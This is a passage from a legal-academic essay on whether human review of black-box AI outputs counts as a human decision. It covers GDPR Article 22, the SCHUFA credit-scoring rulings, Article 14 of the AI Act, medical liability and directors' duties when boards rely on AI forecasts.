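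The objection is also weaker if the documents could have led to a different result. A test report is evidence of judgment if the bank set the pass mark beforehand and rejected models that missed it. MaRisk requires internal auditors to examine practically all of a bank's activities, generally within three years and sooner where there are particular risks. They can ask for records of rejected models, failed tests and suspended models. If there are none, the bank may have been lucky, or it may not have been looking for problems.

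Complete documentation would not be enough for Langenbucher or Strohn. Langenbucher also expects a critical look at the forecast, and Strohn thinks a board may be at fault for introducing the system at all. A bank that followed every procedure could still have chosen carelessly if it had no good reason to prefer a black-box model to its scorecard.

More documentation does not necessarily mean more care, and supervisors have recently given banks more discretion. According to the letter accompanying BaFin's new circular, *Mindestanforderungen an das Risikomanagement* (2026), the revision relies more on principles and is meant to be much less complex, without generally lowering the standard. A bank with fewer detailed instructions has to decide for itself which controls its model needs, and this may lead it to think harder about them or to do less.

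The European Central Bank (EZB) has gone further for banks' internal credit-risk models. Since 1 October 2026, a bank has been able to put major changes into effect shortly after submitting a complete application, provided that its internal control function credibly confirms that the revised model meets the requirements. This makes the bank's own confirmation more important, though someone could sign it without much thought. The central bank also sets a floor that limits how far a new model can reduce the bank's capital requirement, which limits the damage a careless confirmation can do.

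## What the law counts as a human decision

If a bank employee signs a loan refusal that a model recommended, it may be unclear whether she made the decision or only passed on the model's output. Data protection law has the most detailed test for this, because it restricts fully automated decisions. The AI Act regulates how developers build systems that people have to oversee, and medical law concerns how carefully a physician reached a diagnosis.

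### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22(1) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Although the wording describes a right, the Court of Justice of the European Union treats it as a prohibition in principle, so a company can violate it even if nobody complains.

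A company may still leave the decision to a machine if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. When a company relies on the contract or on consent, the person can contest the decision, put forward their own view and demand that a human intervene. Article 22 protects only natural persons, so it does not cover a board's forecast of what investors will pay for the company.

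The word "solely" gives companies a reason to involve an employee. Article 22 applies if a bank's software refuses 500 loan applications overnight, but if an employee confirms the refusals the next morning, the bank can argue that the decisions were not solely automated and that the applicants have no right to the safeguards. Regulators and courts have therefore had to work out what the employee must contribute.

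### What the reviewer has to contribute

The EU's national data protection authorities set out criteria for human involvement in joint guidelines, revised in February 2018. A company cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, and an employee who routinely applies the machine's results without influencing them does not count as human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The British regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, also expects reviewers to interpret the machine's recommendation and consider additional factors.

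The United Kingdom has since defined a solely automated decision in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 as one with no meaningful human involvement. Anyone assessing that involvement must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, which is the automated evaluation of personal characteristics.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on such a case in April 2023, after Uber deactivated drivers' accounts because its software found signs of fraud. Uber said its employees had reviewed the cases, but the court was not convinced that their involvement was much more than symbolic.

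German case law sets a lower minimum in one respect, because it accepts a review that only picks out implausible results. In *Automatisiertes Scoringverfahren stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall dar* (2025), the Higher Regional Court of Nuremberg (OLG Nürnberg) explained why it intended to reject an appeal by a man who had sued a credit agency. The court still requires a person who makes the final decision, can depart from the machine's result, takes responsibility for the substance, and has the necessary information and competence. Simply adopting the recommendation is not enough.

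A kind of plausibility check can therefore make a decision count as human in law. This check is less demanding than the one in ISION, where the directors had to examine the particular opinion they relied on. Suppose a loan officer skims 500 recommended refusals and opens the ten that look odd. She has clearly made a decision about those ten applicants. About the other 490, who include anyone wrongly refused for reasons that look reasonable, she has decided only that nothing looked wrong. Under the regulators' guidelines, she should consider the relevant data for each of them.

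None of these criteria depends on how often the reviewer catches the machine's mistakes. A loan officer with training, authority and the whole file could miss most wrong recommendations, as many participants in the experiments did, and her decisions would still count as human. She can also meet the criteria when the model is a black box, because she can consider an applicant's income and debts without knowing how the model weighted them.

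### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA is a private German credit agency that sells companies information about consumers' creditworthiness. Its scores estimate how likely someone is to behave in a certain way, such as repaying a loan, assuming that people with similar characteristics behave similarly. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered whether SCHUFA or the lender makes the decision when a score leads to a refusal.

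A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and demanded that it erase entries she considered incorrect. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It added that its customers made the actual decisions. Hesse's data protection authority rejected her complaint in June 2020. She challenged the rejection in the Administrative Court of Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the Court of Justice.

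The Court of Justice ruled on 7 December 2023 that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The court examined three conditions. First, there must be a decision, a concept the court held to be broad enough to cover the result of a creditworthiness calculation. Second, the decision must be solely automated, and nobody disputed that the score was calculated this way. Third, the decision must significantly affect the person. The court considered this condition met because, according to the Wiesbaden court, banks refuse a loan in almost all cases if the score is too low.

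The court was concerned that companies could otherwise avoid Article 22 by dividing the work. SCHUFA would be treated as only preparing the decision, so the rules would not apply to it. They might apply to the lender, but the lender generally could not explain the score because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, an analysis of the later German case law, calls this arrangement organised irresponsibility.

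A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) criticizes this reasoning, finding it less clear than the court did that a score can be a decision. It notes that the court relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of how banks behave. If lenders followed the scores less closely, the same calculation by SCHUFA would not be a decision.

The regulators' criteria concern what the employee does, and the judgment adds a second test of how much the score determines the outcome. Having a bank employee make the final decision therefore does not help SCHUFA if she refuses almost everyone with a low score. It is less clear whether the output of a bank's own model counts as a decision in this sense when an employee has the final say. The court reasoned from a case with three parties, and a bank that calculates the score itself cannot claim that someone else has the information.

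### When a score is decisive

The Court of Justice did not find that all lenders draw strongly on SCHUFA's scores, so national courts had to decide what proof to require. *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions*, a survey by the law blog PayTechLaw, shows how much German courts differed. The Regional Court of Leipzig considered an abstract risk sufficient. Because SCHUFA has a central role in the credit market, the court in Bayreuth presumed that its score was decisive, and awarded a man €3,000 after SCHUFA failed to rebut the presumption.

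The higher regional courts in Nuremberg and Munich wanted proof about the particular refusal. In the Nuremberg case, the agency had told three banks that the claimant had a less than 4% probability of meeting his obligations. But the court found that other information, including two payment defaults and an entry in the public register of debtors, could explain the two refusals he relied on. It reasoned that facts about the person are more informative to a lender than a statistical estimate. It added that the agency did not know his income or assets, so lenders had to find these out. OLG München (2025) likewise held that Article 22 does not protect people from the mere calculation of a score.

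Austria's Supreme Administrative Court took the same approach in Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026). A mail-order company had looked up a man's score in 2019, and its system could automatically refuse to let customers pay by invoice or in instalments if their score was poor. The lower court had treated that possibility as enough. The Supreme Administrative Court overturned the ruling because the lower court had not established that the company actually made a decision about him.

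On 21 October 2026, Germany's Federal Court of Justice overturned rulings by the Higher Regional Court of Dresden that had largely favoured four people who wanted SCHUFA to explain their scores. According to Berliner Zeitung's *Schufa-Urteil* (2026), it did so because the Dresden court had not examined whether the scores had determined any actual decision. But the Federal Court of Justice also made this easier to prove. Claimants need only show that SCHUFA sent a company their score and that the company made an unfavourable decision at around the same time. Courts will then presume that the score was decisive, although SCHUFA can rebut this, according to *Neues Schufa-Urteil stärkt Schuldner* (2026).

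The presumption helps someone who has just been refused a loan, but not someone who wants to check a score before applying. In Berliner Morgenpost's *Schufa*, Martin Baumann of the privacy organisation noyb objects that requiring people to show harm first gradually erodes their right to information. The presumption is difficult for SCHUFA to rebut because the best evidence against it is in the lender's files. The Nuremberg court had observed that an agency has no more insight into its customers' decisions than the applicant does.

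### Germany's new scoring rule

The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that section 31 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act authorised automated scoring, because the section regulated only the use of scores, not their calculation. The legislature has replaced section 31 with a new section 37a, which takes effect on 20 November 2026. The Bundestag adopted the new section on 17 April, according to Freie Wähler's *§ 37a Bundesdatenschutzgesetz*, a motion in the Bavarian parliament that calls for an early evaluation of the provision.

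The committee text in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026) allows companies to calculate and use such scores automatically. However, they may not score minors or base a score on a person's age, sex, name, address, social media data or bank account transactions, or on sensitive data such as health information. The data they do use must be demonstrably relevant under a recognised statistical method.

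In return, people can contest a decision that rests on a score, put forward their own view and demand a decision by a natural person. A human therefore reviews the case only after the machine has decided, and only if someone objects. Suppose a bank's software refuses 1,000 applicants and 30 of them object. The bank needs 30 proper reviews instead of 1,000, so it can spend much more time on each. The other 970 never get a human decision, including those who did not know they could ask for one.

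The committee text does not specify what the natural person must examine. If the bank gives an objection to an employee who looks up the same score and confirms the refusal, the applicant gains very little. The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, which German lenders must also follow from 20 November, goes further in one respect. It gives consumers a right to human intervention whenever a credit check involves automated processing of their data, even if the decision is not solely automated.

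### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 22 of the GDPR applies to individual decisions, while Article 14 of the AI Act applies to the design of high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. Claus therefore describes the GDPR's approach as procedural and the Act's as system-based. Under the Act, the provider must develop the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the deployer to take, or both.

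Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations and notice when it malfunctions. For a credit model, the provider might document the error rate for self-employed applicants and have the software display a warning when an income is outside the range of the training data. The design must also help overseers remain aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly. They must be free to ignore, override or reverse any output, and they need a stop button or a similar way to halt the system safely. These requirements apply only as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

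Article 14 concerns what overseers are able to do, so a provider can comply even if a bank's loan officers never override a recommendation. Article 26 separately requires the bank to appoint competent overseers and give them the necessary authority.

Article 14 also does not generally require a person to decide each case. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where at least two competent people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. For a credit model, an employee who monitors the refusal rate and can stop the system might satisfy Article 14. The refusals would still be solely automated under Article 22, because nobody considered the applicants.

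Whether a black-box model can satisfy Article 14 depends mainly on what it means to interpret an output correctly. Suppose a model estimates an applicant's probability of default at 12%. On a modest reading, the loan officer interprets this correctly if she knows what the model counts as a default, over what period, and that about 120 of every 1,000 past applicants with this figure defaulted. The provider can find this out from results alone. On a stricter reading, she would also have to know which facts about this applicant produced the 12%, and a post-hoc explanation may not reliably identify them.

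The wording favours the modest reading. Article 14 mentions interpretation tools only as an example of what overseers should take into account. Article 13 requires the instructions to describe the system's ability to provide information that explains its output, but only "where applicable", which suggests that some high-risk systems will not have this ability. The argument for the stricter reading is that the power to override a recommendation does little good if the overseer cannot tell when to use it. This argument is more persuasive when the overseer has only the output. A loan officer who can examine an applicant's finances has other grounds for disagreeing with the model.

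Like the other postponed high-risk rules, Article 14 will not apply to credit models until 2 December 2027. For AI in products that need an independent safety assessment under other EU laws, such as many medical devices, the Digital Omnibus moved the date from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The Commission proposed a delay because the technical standards for compliance were not ready. A privately used system already on the market by the relevant date generally has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, so a bank could keep using an unchanged model for years without complying.

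### What a physician has to do

German medical law has no separate test for whether a physician or a model made a diagnosis. Under section 630a of the Civil Code, physicians must normally treat patients according to the professional standards generally accepted at the time, whether or not they use a model.

German courts are cautious about holding a physician liable for misreading medical evidence, because symptoms are often ambiguous and a careful doctor can be wrong. They are stricter with a physician who did not carry out an examination that the patient's condition required. Under section 630h, such an omission can shift the burden of proof, so the physician must show that it did not cause the harm.

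Suppose a model classifies a mole as harmless that is later found to be cancer. A dermatologist who examined the mole closely, asked whether it had changed and reached the same defensible conclusion may not be liable. But if the standard of care required a biopsy and she skipped it because of the model's result, she failed to gather evidence, and the result is unlikely to excuse her. The physician therefore has to check the evidence herself, much as the lung radiologists went back to the scan to check the tool's marks.

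Checking the model's result is harder when it detects something that physicians cannot see, such as signs of heart failure in an electrocardiogram that looks normal. The cardiologist cannot confirm the result by looking at the recording again, but she can order an ultrasound of the heart. If no suitable test exists, or the test is dangerous, she has to rely on the model's track record.

American law treats software differently depending on whether the professional using it can check it. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some software that makes recommendations to health professionals from the definition of a medical device. One condition is that the professionals can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not have to rely primarily on the software. A black-box diagnostic model will usually fail this condition. Physicians may still use it, but it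 is regulated as a medical device, and the Food and Drug Administration may examine evidence of its performance before anyone can sell it. Testing the model partly substitutes for the physician's check of its reasons.

A physician who follows a wrong recommendation without proper examination may owe the patient damages. A loan officer has no comparable duty to the applicant, because a bank is generally free to turn down customers, even for poor reasons, as long as it does not discriminate. Data protection law therefore matters more to a rejected borrower than to a patient.

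### One loan refusal, three forms of review

Suppose a self-employed translator applies for a €10,000 loan. A credit agency's black-box model gives her an 88% chance of repaying. The bank needs about 94% to break even, so its software recommends refusing the loan, and a loan officer refuses it.

In the weakest form of review, the officer receives 300 recommendations in an eight-hour day, or one every 96 seconds. She confirms each with a click and cannot open the files or change the result. The refusal is solely automated under both the regulators' guidelines and the Nuremberg court's criteria, because she has no influence on it. The bank has violated Article 22 unless an exception applies. The agency's score is itself a decision too, because nothing else determined the outcome.

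Suppose the bank trains the officer, gives her ten minutes for each application and allows her to override the software, but shows her only the score and the application form, whose contents the model has already used. She could notice an obvious typing error in the translator's income, so the Nuremberg court would probably accept this as a human decision if she actually looks for implausible results. The regulators' guidelines are harder to satisfy, because the form is unlikely to contain all the relevant data about a freelancer whose income varies.

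Without other evidence, the officer also has little reason to depart from the score, so it will probably remain decisive. The law could then treat the bank's refusal as a human decision and the agency's score as an automated one.

With independent evidence, the officer can reach her own conclusion. She reads the translator's tax assessments and bank statements and finds an average monthly income of €3,400 after tax and regular spending of €2,300, so a monthly repayment of €300 would leave €800. The decision is hers if she also learns that the translator's largest client has just left, and she refuses the loan for that reason.

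Suppose instead that the client is still there and the officer thinks the translator can afford the loan, but the bank's rules forbid lending to anyone who scores below 94%. The score has determined the refusal despite the officer's careful work. PayTechLaw warns banks that using a score as a knock-out criterion risks triggering Article 22.

| Form of review | Is the bank's refusal solely automated? | Is the agency's score itself a decision? | Does the bank meet the AI Act's oversight duty (from December 2027)? |
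|---|---|---|---|
| Click | Yes | Yes | No, the officer has no authority |
| Authority without added information | Probably not in Nuremberg, doubtful under the regulators' guidelines | Probably, if she nearly always follows it | Possibly, if she knows the model's limitations |
| Independent evidence | No, unless a fixed cut-off binds her | Only if it outweighs her evidence | Probably, if she knows the model's limitations and can override it |

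German consumer credit law encourages banks to gather independent evidence, but only to a limited extent. Section 505b of the Civil Code requires lenders to assess borrowers' income, spending and other financial circumstances in proportion to the type, length, size and risks of the loan. iff's *Umsetzung Verbraucherkreditrichtlinie* (2026) says the law does not clearly define what information a lender must ask for. Lenders must make the assessment before granting a loan, but a bank that turns the translator away because of her score never reaches that stage, so the duty does little to protect her from a refusal that nobody has examined.

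The translator sees a score followed by a refusal, whichever way the officer worked. Under the October 2026 judgments, a court can presume from this that the score was decisive. A note in the bank's file about the lost client could rebut the presumption, while a record of a click would support it.

The bank's overall refusal rate is much weaker evidence. Suppose 1,000 applicants score below 94%, and officers who examine their finances find independent reasons to refuse 950 of them. The bank refuses 95% of low-scoring applicants, which resembles the "almost all cases" in the SCHUFA judgment, even though the officers did not rely on the score. The bank could measure the score's influence by hiding it from officers for a random sample of these applications. If they still refuse about 95%, the score has little influence, but if they refuse only 60%, it has a great deal.

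## Whether the substitutes hand the decision to the machine

Even if a company monitors its model, trains its directors and documents every step, nobody on the board may know why the forecast is €650 million. Some lawyers conclude that the model has then made the decision, whoever signs it. Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024), in *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?*, argue that nobody can really check the plausibility of a black-box model's output, and that other scholars have therefore proposed easier requirements, such as learning the model's basic functions and monitoring it regularly. They reject these substitutes because people who comply with them still cannot control the model's decisions effectively, so "decision-making authority shifts from human to machine". In their view, a board does not regain any authority by documenting its decisions, appointing a chief information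 officer, issuing internal rules on AI or training its managers.

### The argument step by step

Fresz and colleagues give their conclusion in a few sentences. It seems to rest on three premises:

1. A person decides on a proposal only if he or she is able to reject it for a reason.
2. A reviewer without access to the model's reasons has no reason specific to the case for rejecting its recommendation.
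3. Monitoring, familiarisation and organisational duties supply only general reasons for trusting or distrusting the model.
4. Therefore, if a company relies on these substitutes, the model determines the result and the person merely approves it.

The words "for a reason" matter because a director who rejects forecasts by tossing a coin can say no but isn't using judgment. On this argument, general reasons are not enough, because they apply equally to every recommendation. Suppose the directors know only that the model was right about 95% of earlier offerings. That is as good a reason to accept a forecast of €900 million as one of €650 million. If they would accept either forecast, the company goes public in one case and abandons the offering in the other, and nothing the directors contributed explains the difference.

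No single author defends every step. Montagnani and Passador (2026), two Bocconi professors who would make familiarisation a condition of legal protection, come closest to the idea that deciding requires a real possibility of rejection. In *Fiduciary Duties and Business Judgment Rule 2.0 in the EU AI Act Age*, they argue that courts have no reason to defer to directors' discretion if the directors never exercised it.

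The premise about missing reasons goes back to Dubovitskaya and Buchholz's *The Management and the Advice of (Un)Explainable AI* (2023). They find that the opacity of conventional AI conflicts with the duty to check expert advice for plausibility, but think explainable AI can resolve part of the conflict. According to Fresz and colleagues, the American lawyer Alfred Cowger takes a similar view, arguing that a director who relies on an unexplainable model makes an unfounded decision and breaches the duty of care. Fresz and colleagues name Martin Petrin among the many scholars who disagree and see no problem with black-box models as long as the company organises its monitoring properly and the results are correct.

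Fresz and colleagues themselves claim that the substitutes are too general, a criticism they direct mainly at Möslein's 2018 proposal. They also draw the conclusion about lost authority.

### Reasons from outside the model

A reviewer can have a reason specific to the case without knowing how the model reached its output. If investors have told the company's banks that they would pay €850 million, the directors have a good reason to reject a forecast of €650 million. Familiarisation can also contribute to such a reason. The general fact that a lending model is unreliable for restaurants becomes a specific reason for doubt when the applicant runs a restaurant.

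Fresz and colleagues want a model to provide an estimate of its confidence with each output, because its overall accuracy shows that it is qualified for a type of task but not for the case in hand. A forecast of €650 million, give or take €250 million, gives the directors a reason to look further that a margin of €30 million would not. But the estimate comes from the same data as the forecast, so a model trained on data from a boom may report high confidence in a wrong forecast.

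Their own remedy, that boards use post-hoc explanations, also poses a problem for the argument. They accept that most current methods do not guarantee that an explanation matches the model. They recommend comparing the results of several methods, but admit that all of them may agree and still be wrong. If directors keep their authority only when they know the model's actual reasons, they could lose it under this arrangement too. Fresz and colleagues point out that human experts may also decide for reasons they do not mention, yet nobody concludes that a board that follows its lawyers has stopped running the company.

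A weaker version of the argument still holds despite these objections. The less evidence a board has apart from the model's output, the more the model determines the result. This applies fully to directors who have no new facts, no outside evidence and no particular reason to think their company is unusual.

### Authority, influence and liability

A claim that authority has shifted may mean that someone else has the legal power to decide, that someone else's contribution determines the result, or that someone else is answerable for it. Any one of these can be true without the others.

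The board keeps the legal power to decide. German law allows only natural persons with full legal capacity to sit on a management or supervisory board. *AI, Boardrooms and the Law* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Freshfields, notes that most jurisdictions still require human directors and officers, so AI may support them but not replace them. These rules do not prevent a board from adopting every forecast it receives.

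Actual influence is harder to see. Suppose the directors of an investment company write down their views on 100 proposed acquisitions before they see a model's recommendations, and disagree with the model about 30. After seeing the recommendations, they keep their own view in three of these cases and adopt the model's in 27. They had full legal power over all 100 decisions, but their own views made a difference in only three. The minutes would show that the board and the model agreed in 97 cases, but not that the directors had switched to the model's view in 27 of them. The shareholders may be better off because the directors deferred to the model.

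A Hong Kong venture capital firm reportedly gave an algorithm called Vital a vote on its investments. Mozzarelli and Schneider (2026), in *AI and Strategic Decisions*, explain that Vital was not a director under Hong Kong law. The rest of the board treated it as a member with observer status, and the human directors kept all the duties and liability. Mozzarelli and Schneider doubt that changing the law to let an algorithm become a director would help. Company law influences directors through incentives, duties and the threat of damages, none of which works on software, so the liability would fall on people anyway.

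Some of the influence that directors lose goes to people at the supplier rather than to the machine, since they chose the training data and what the model should optimise. In Montagnani and Passador's example, one of the directors secretly has a financial interest in the supplier of a system that recommends acquisitions. The system's training data may favour targets that suit that interest, even if the director never interferes. The board would then be following conflicted advice without knowing it, which is close to what went wrong in ISION. Mozzarelli and Schneider add that a company can monitor a system only as far as the manufacturer's design and instructions allow.

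The most troubling case is when the board has the legal power, the supplier has the influence and nobody is liable. The business judgment rule may protect directors who reasonably believed the forecast, and the supplier may have excluded its own liability in the contract. The company then bears the loss. Montagnani and Passador warn that in such cases the rule would protect abdication rather than discretion. They would keep the rule, but think it remains defensible only if AI informs the directors' judgment rather than replacing it.

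### Why directors may prefer to follow the model

Directors may soon have little choice but to consult a model. Helleringer and Möslein expect this duty to follow from the existing rule that directors must be adequately informed. In the Delaware case *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the court found directors in breach for preparing badly rather than for what they decided. As AI becomes more accurate and affordable, directors will find it harder to justify not using it. They do not have to use every source and may weigh the cost of information, but Helleringer and Möslein note that courts examine that assessment more closely than the business decision itself.

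Directors can be required to consult a model without being required to follow it, and Helleringer and Möslein explicitly leave room for intuition when there are no relevant data. But they also suggest that courts may one day require directors to use AI to correct their biases, such as the tendency to look for evidence that confirms what they already believe. If the board had to consult the model for that reason, a director who overrides its answer because it contradicts her experience will appear to have given in to that bias.

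Consulting the model also leaves a record. If the directors launch the offering despite a forecast of €650 million and investors offer €640 million, the company's lawyers will find the forecast in the file. In a German court, the directors have to prove that they did not breach their duties, so they must then explain why they went ahead anyway.

Experiments on medical liability suggest how people judge such cases. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave about 2,000 American adults scenarios in which a physician's treatment had harmed a patient. The scenarios varied in which treatment an AI recommended and whether the physician followed the recommendation. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged a physician who followed it more favourably than one who did not. When it recommended unusual care, they did not similarly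 favour a physician who rejected the advice and gave standard care.

In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein et al., 2025), American adults acted as jurors in a case about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 56% sided with the patient when the radiologist had not used AI, and about 73% did when an AI had found the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed. When the AI had also missed the bleed, about 50% sided with the patient, but the difference from the 56% could easily be chance. Telling participants how often the AI raised false alarms made them more lenient towards a radiologist who had overruled it.

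These were laypeople reading short medical cases. German courts do not use juries in such lawsuits, nor does Delaware's Court of Chancery, and the business judgment rule exists partly to stop judges from being wise after the event. But even a modest difference in legal risk can change what a director does. Suppose a director expects a 5% risk of liability if she follows a wrong forecast, and a 30% risk if she overrides a right one. She is 70% sure that the forecast is wrong. Following it exposes her to a risk of 3.5% (0.7 × 5%), while overriding it exposes her to 9% (0.3 × 30%). If p is the probability that the forecast is wrong, overriding is the safer choice for her only if

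p × 5% > (1 − p) × 30%

She would have to be about 86% sure to override the forecast. If both mistakes cost the company the same, it would want her to override it once she was more than 50% sure.

Legal risk discourages directors mainly from overriding the model's warnings, because everyone can see the damage if the board ignores a warning and the offering fails. When the board declines an offering the model recommended, the company may lose a good opportunity, but nobody can prove what investors would have paid. In Bernstein and colleagues' experiment, too, the radiologist had dismissed a warning that proved right.

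### Langenbucher's reply

In her 2025 paper, Langenbucher answers that critics of black-box models focus on one element of a decision and overlook the rest. Abdication traditionally means that a board trades away its discretion. This obviously happens when a board commits itself to following an AI's recommendations, just as if it had promised to obey a person, but not when a director looks up a fact with a search engine. Whether anyone can explain the AI makes no difference.

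Most uses fall between these extremes. Few directors understand how a search engine, a pocket calculator or satellite navigation produces its results, but nobody thinks they hand over the company by using them. According to Langenbucher, this is because such tools contribute one element to a decision the board otherwise makes itself. She therefore considers the ban on abdication too crude for these cases. Courts should ask how the board used the AI in its overall judgment.

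Her second point is that directors constantly act on predictions they cannot verify. A bank that closes branches does not know how customers will react, and a manufacturer does not know when tastes will change. The decision is still the board's if the board understands the risk, estimates its consequences and reaches a reasonable conclusion. An AI's forecast can be a known unknown of the same kind, as in the AlphaFold example.

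A reviewer can have grounds to reject a proposal without knowing the model's reasons for it. Directors deciding whether to invest in a drug can reject it because the tests are too expensive, the market is too small or a competitor is two years ahead. These reasons are specific to the case, and none concerns how AlphaFold works.

In ECGI's *Interview with Katja Langenbucher*, she contrasts AlphaFold with a model that forecasts how judges in several countries will decide a complicated legal question. Explanations can help the board judge how reliable such a forecast is, although she thinks the quality of the data and the limits of AI's legal reasoning may matter more.

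### Four fields of judicial scrutiny

Langenbucher regards abdication as rare, so she uses a control matrix instead to distinguish harmless uses from worrying ones. The vertical axis is trust, which is how much discretion the law gives the board for this kind of decision. Business judgments are at the top, and matters the law regulates, such as compliance and risk management, are at the bottom. The horizontal axis is ownership, which is high if the board reached the decision largely by itself and low if it mostly adopted what someone or something else proposed. The less trust and ownership a decision involves, the more closely a court should examine it. Both are matters of degree, and different parts of one decision can fall in different places on the matrix.

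Langenbucher placed an example in each field in her 2023 editorial:

| | High ownership: AI contributes little | Low ownership: AI contributes much |
|---|---|---|
| **High trust: business judgment** | AlphaFold prompts the board to invest in a new drug. Lightest scrutiny. | An AI trades securities and the board stops supervising it. Closer scrutiny. |
| **Low trust: legal requirement** | An AI screens employees' e-mails, and the board is responsible for investigating anything suspicious. Closer scrutiny. | An AI takes over most of a bank's risk measurement. Closest scrutiny, with an ISION plausibility check. |

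In the trading example, the law still leaves the board wide discretion, but the board has largely stopped using it. In the e-mail example, the board keeps control of the investigation but has less discretion, because the law may require the bank to have such controls. In 2023, Langenbucher wanted courts to examine the e-mail example more closely than either business example, whereas her 2025 paper treats the two mixed fields as roughly equal. The bank's risk measurement is in the same field as ISION, which combined a legal question with heavy reliance on a lawyer.

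Lending shows why one decision may need several places in the matrix. The choice to automate lending, the budget and the interest rates are business judgments. Compliance with the ban on discrimination is not, so a possible breach does not count as a known unknown. Langenbucher would have courts look very closely at a black-box model that makes lending decisions automatically. She favours a model that uses a short list of known data and can provide the reasons for choosing one applicant over another. Courts would still examine that model more closely than the AlphaFold investment, because the law leaves the board less discretion.

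This comparison partly supports Langenbucher's critics. The explainable model and the black-box model may make the same number of lending decisions, so AI may contribute equally in both cases. Yet she scores the explainable model high for ownership and the black-box model very low. Ownership then depends on whether the board can find out the reasons for a decision, as Dubovitskaya and Buchholz argue. She can answer that reasons matter in lending because the law prohibits some of them, while no law prohibits a reason for valuing a company at €650 million. But then explainability should affect how well the board complies with the law, not how much it owns its decision.

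The matrix indicates how closely a court should look, but not what it should look for, and Langenbucher leaves the details of directors' duties to later research. This is a particular problem in the field with the closest scrutiny, where she prescribes the plausibility check. A bank that has handed most of its risk measurement to a black-box model must therefore pass a check that Fresz and colleagues consider impossible. In 2023, Langenbucher suggested that directors could address this by examining the data and following up their doubts, but she accepted that risk management may require a forecast that someone can reproduce.

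### When the forecast settles the matter

Her reply works best when the forecast is one consideration among several. The share offering is a harder case because a company that needs €800 million may base its whole decision on a valuation of €650 million.

Suppose the model's errors in the supplier's record follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of €100 million. The chance that investors will pay at least €800 million is then about 7%. As in the earlier example, a failed offering would cost the company €20 million and abandoning a good one would cost €5 million. Launching makes sense only if the chance of success is above 80%, so the board abandons the plan.

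A second company gets the same forecast but must repay a large loan next year, and missing a successful offering would cost it €400 million. For this company, launching makes sense if the chance of success is above 4.8%:

20 / (20 + 400) ≈ 0.048

The second board goes ahead, though both boards accept the same unexplained forecast, and each has a good reason for its decision. A director can therefore reject what a forecast seems to recommend without rejecting the forecast. This is a gap in the argument that authority has shifted, because a forecast does not include the company's goals, finances or willingness to take risks.

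The model still had great influence on the first board. A forecast of €900 million would have raised the chance of success to 84%, and the board would have launched. But human advice can be just as decisive. If a lawyer correctly advises that a plan is illegal, the board has to drop it, but it is still the board that runs the company. The court in ISION objected that the managers had accepted their lawyer's advice without examining it, not that the advice had influenced them. When a forecast settles the matter, the important question is therefore whether the board had good grounds to rely on it. For the 7% chance, those grounds depend on the supplier's record.

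The board's contribution shrinks further if the model gives a recommendation instead of a forecast. If the output is simply "do not go public", somebody, probably the supplier, has already decided how bad a failed offering is compared with a missed opportunity, and has probably decided it for an average company. The second board would follow this recommendation and be worse off unless it noticed that its own situation was different. Directors can avoid this by asking for a forecast with a margin of error and applying their own figures.

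In routine decisions, a company often fixes those figures in advance. If a lender refuses everyone with less than a 94% chance of repaying, its loan officers have nothing to decide, but its managers made a decision when they set the limit. Mozzarelli and Schneider accept nearly full automation here. In what they call complete decisions, people have already used their discretion to write a protocol and the machine only carries it out, so monitoring may be enough.

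They think the same arrangement fails for strategic decisions, such as a merger or the choice of a board member, because nobody can write down a complete protocol for them. A model may predict a candidate's performance from measurable data without accounting for whether she can work with the chief executive. It can then optimise its target perfectly and still recommend the wrong person. Monitoring designed to protect health, safety or fundamental rights will not catch such mistakes, since a bad merger need not violate anyone's rights.

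This distinction sensibly limits the authority argument, but it suits a simple scorecard better than a black-box model. Mozzarelli and Schneider assume that people can easily check whether the machine has followed the protocol. With a neural network, managers chose the 94% limit, which determines what is done with the probabilities, but nobody chose how the network calculates the probability for a self-employed translator.

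A board that never disagrees with an AI may have handed it the decision. In 2023, Langenbucher treated abdication as a largely theoretical case, such as rules of procedure that bind the board to an AI. In 2025, Langenbucher includes a board that "effectively" commits itself, which could happen without any written rule. Suppose a board has followed 40 recommendations in a row. If it had a 10% chance of overriding each one, a run like this would occur only about 1.5% of the time (0.9⁴⁰). The run does not prove a commitment, because the model may have been excellent or the directors may have agreed with it. But the directors should be able to say what would have made them refuse. If they recorded beforehand that they would set the forecast aside after a market crash or the loss of a major customer, they have evidence that they kept their discretion. If they cannot name any such circumstance,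 they have only a formal power to refuse.

### Oversight that protects a bad model

Company law could respond by demanding more procedure, but Montagnani and Passador fear that the AI Act pushes companies towards what the accounting scholar Michael Power called "rituals of verification". Checklists, audit trails and certificates satisfy the authorities while the model stays as opaque as before, and directors come to treat the completed paperwork as proof of good judgment.

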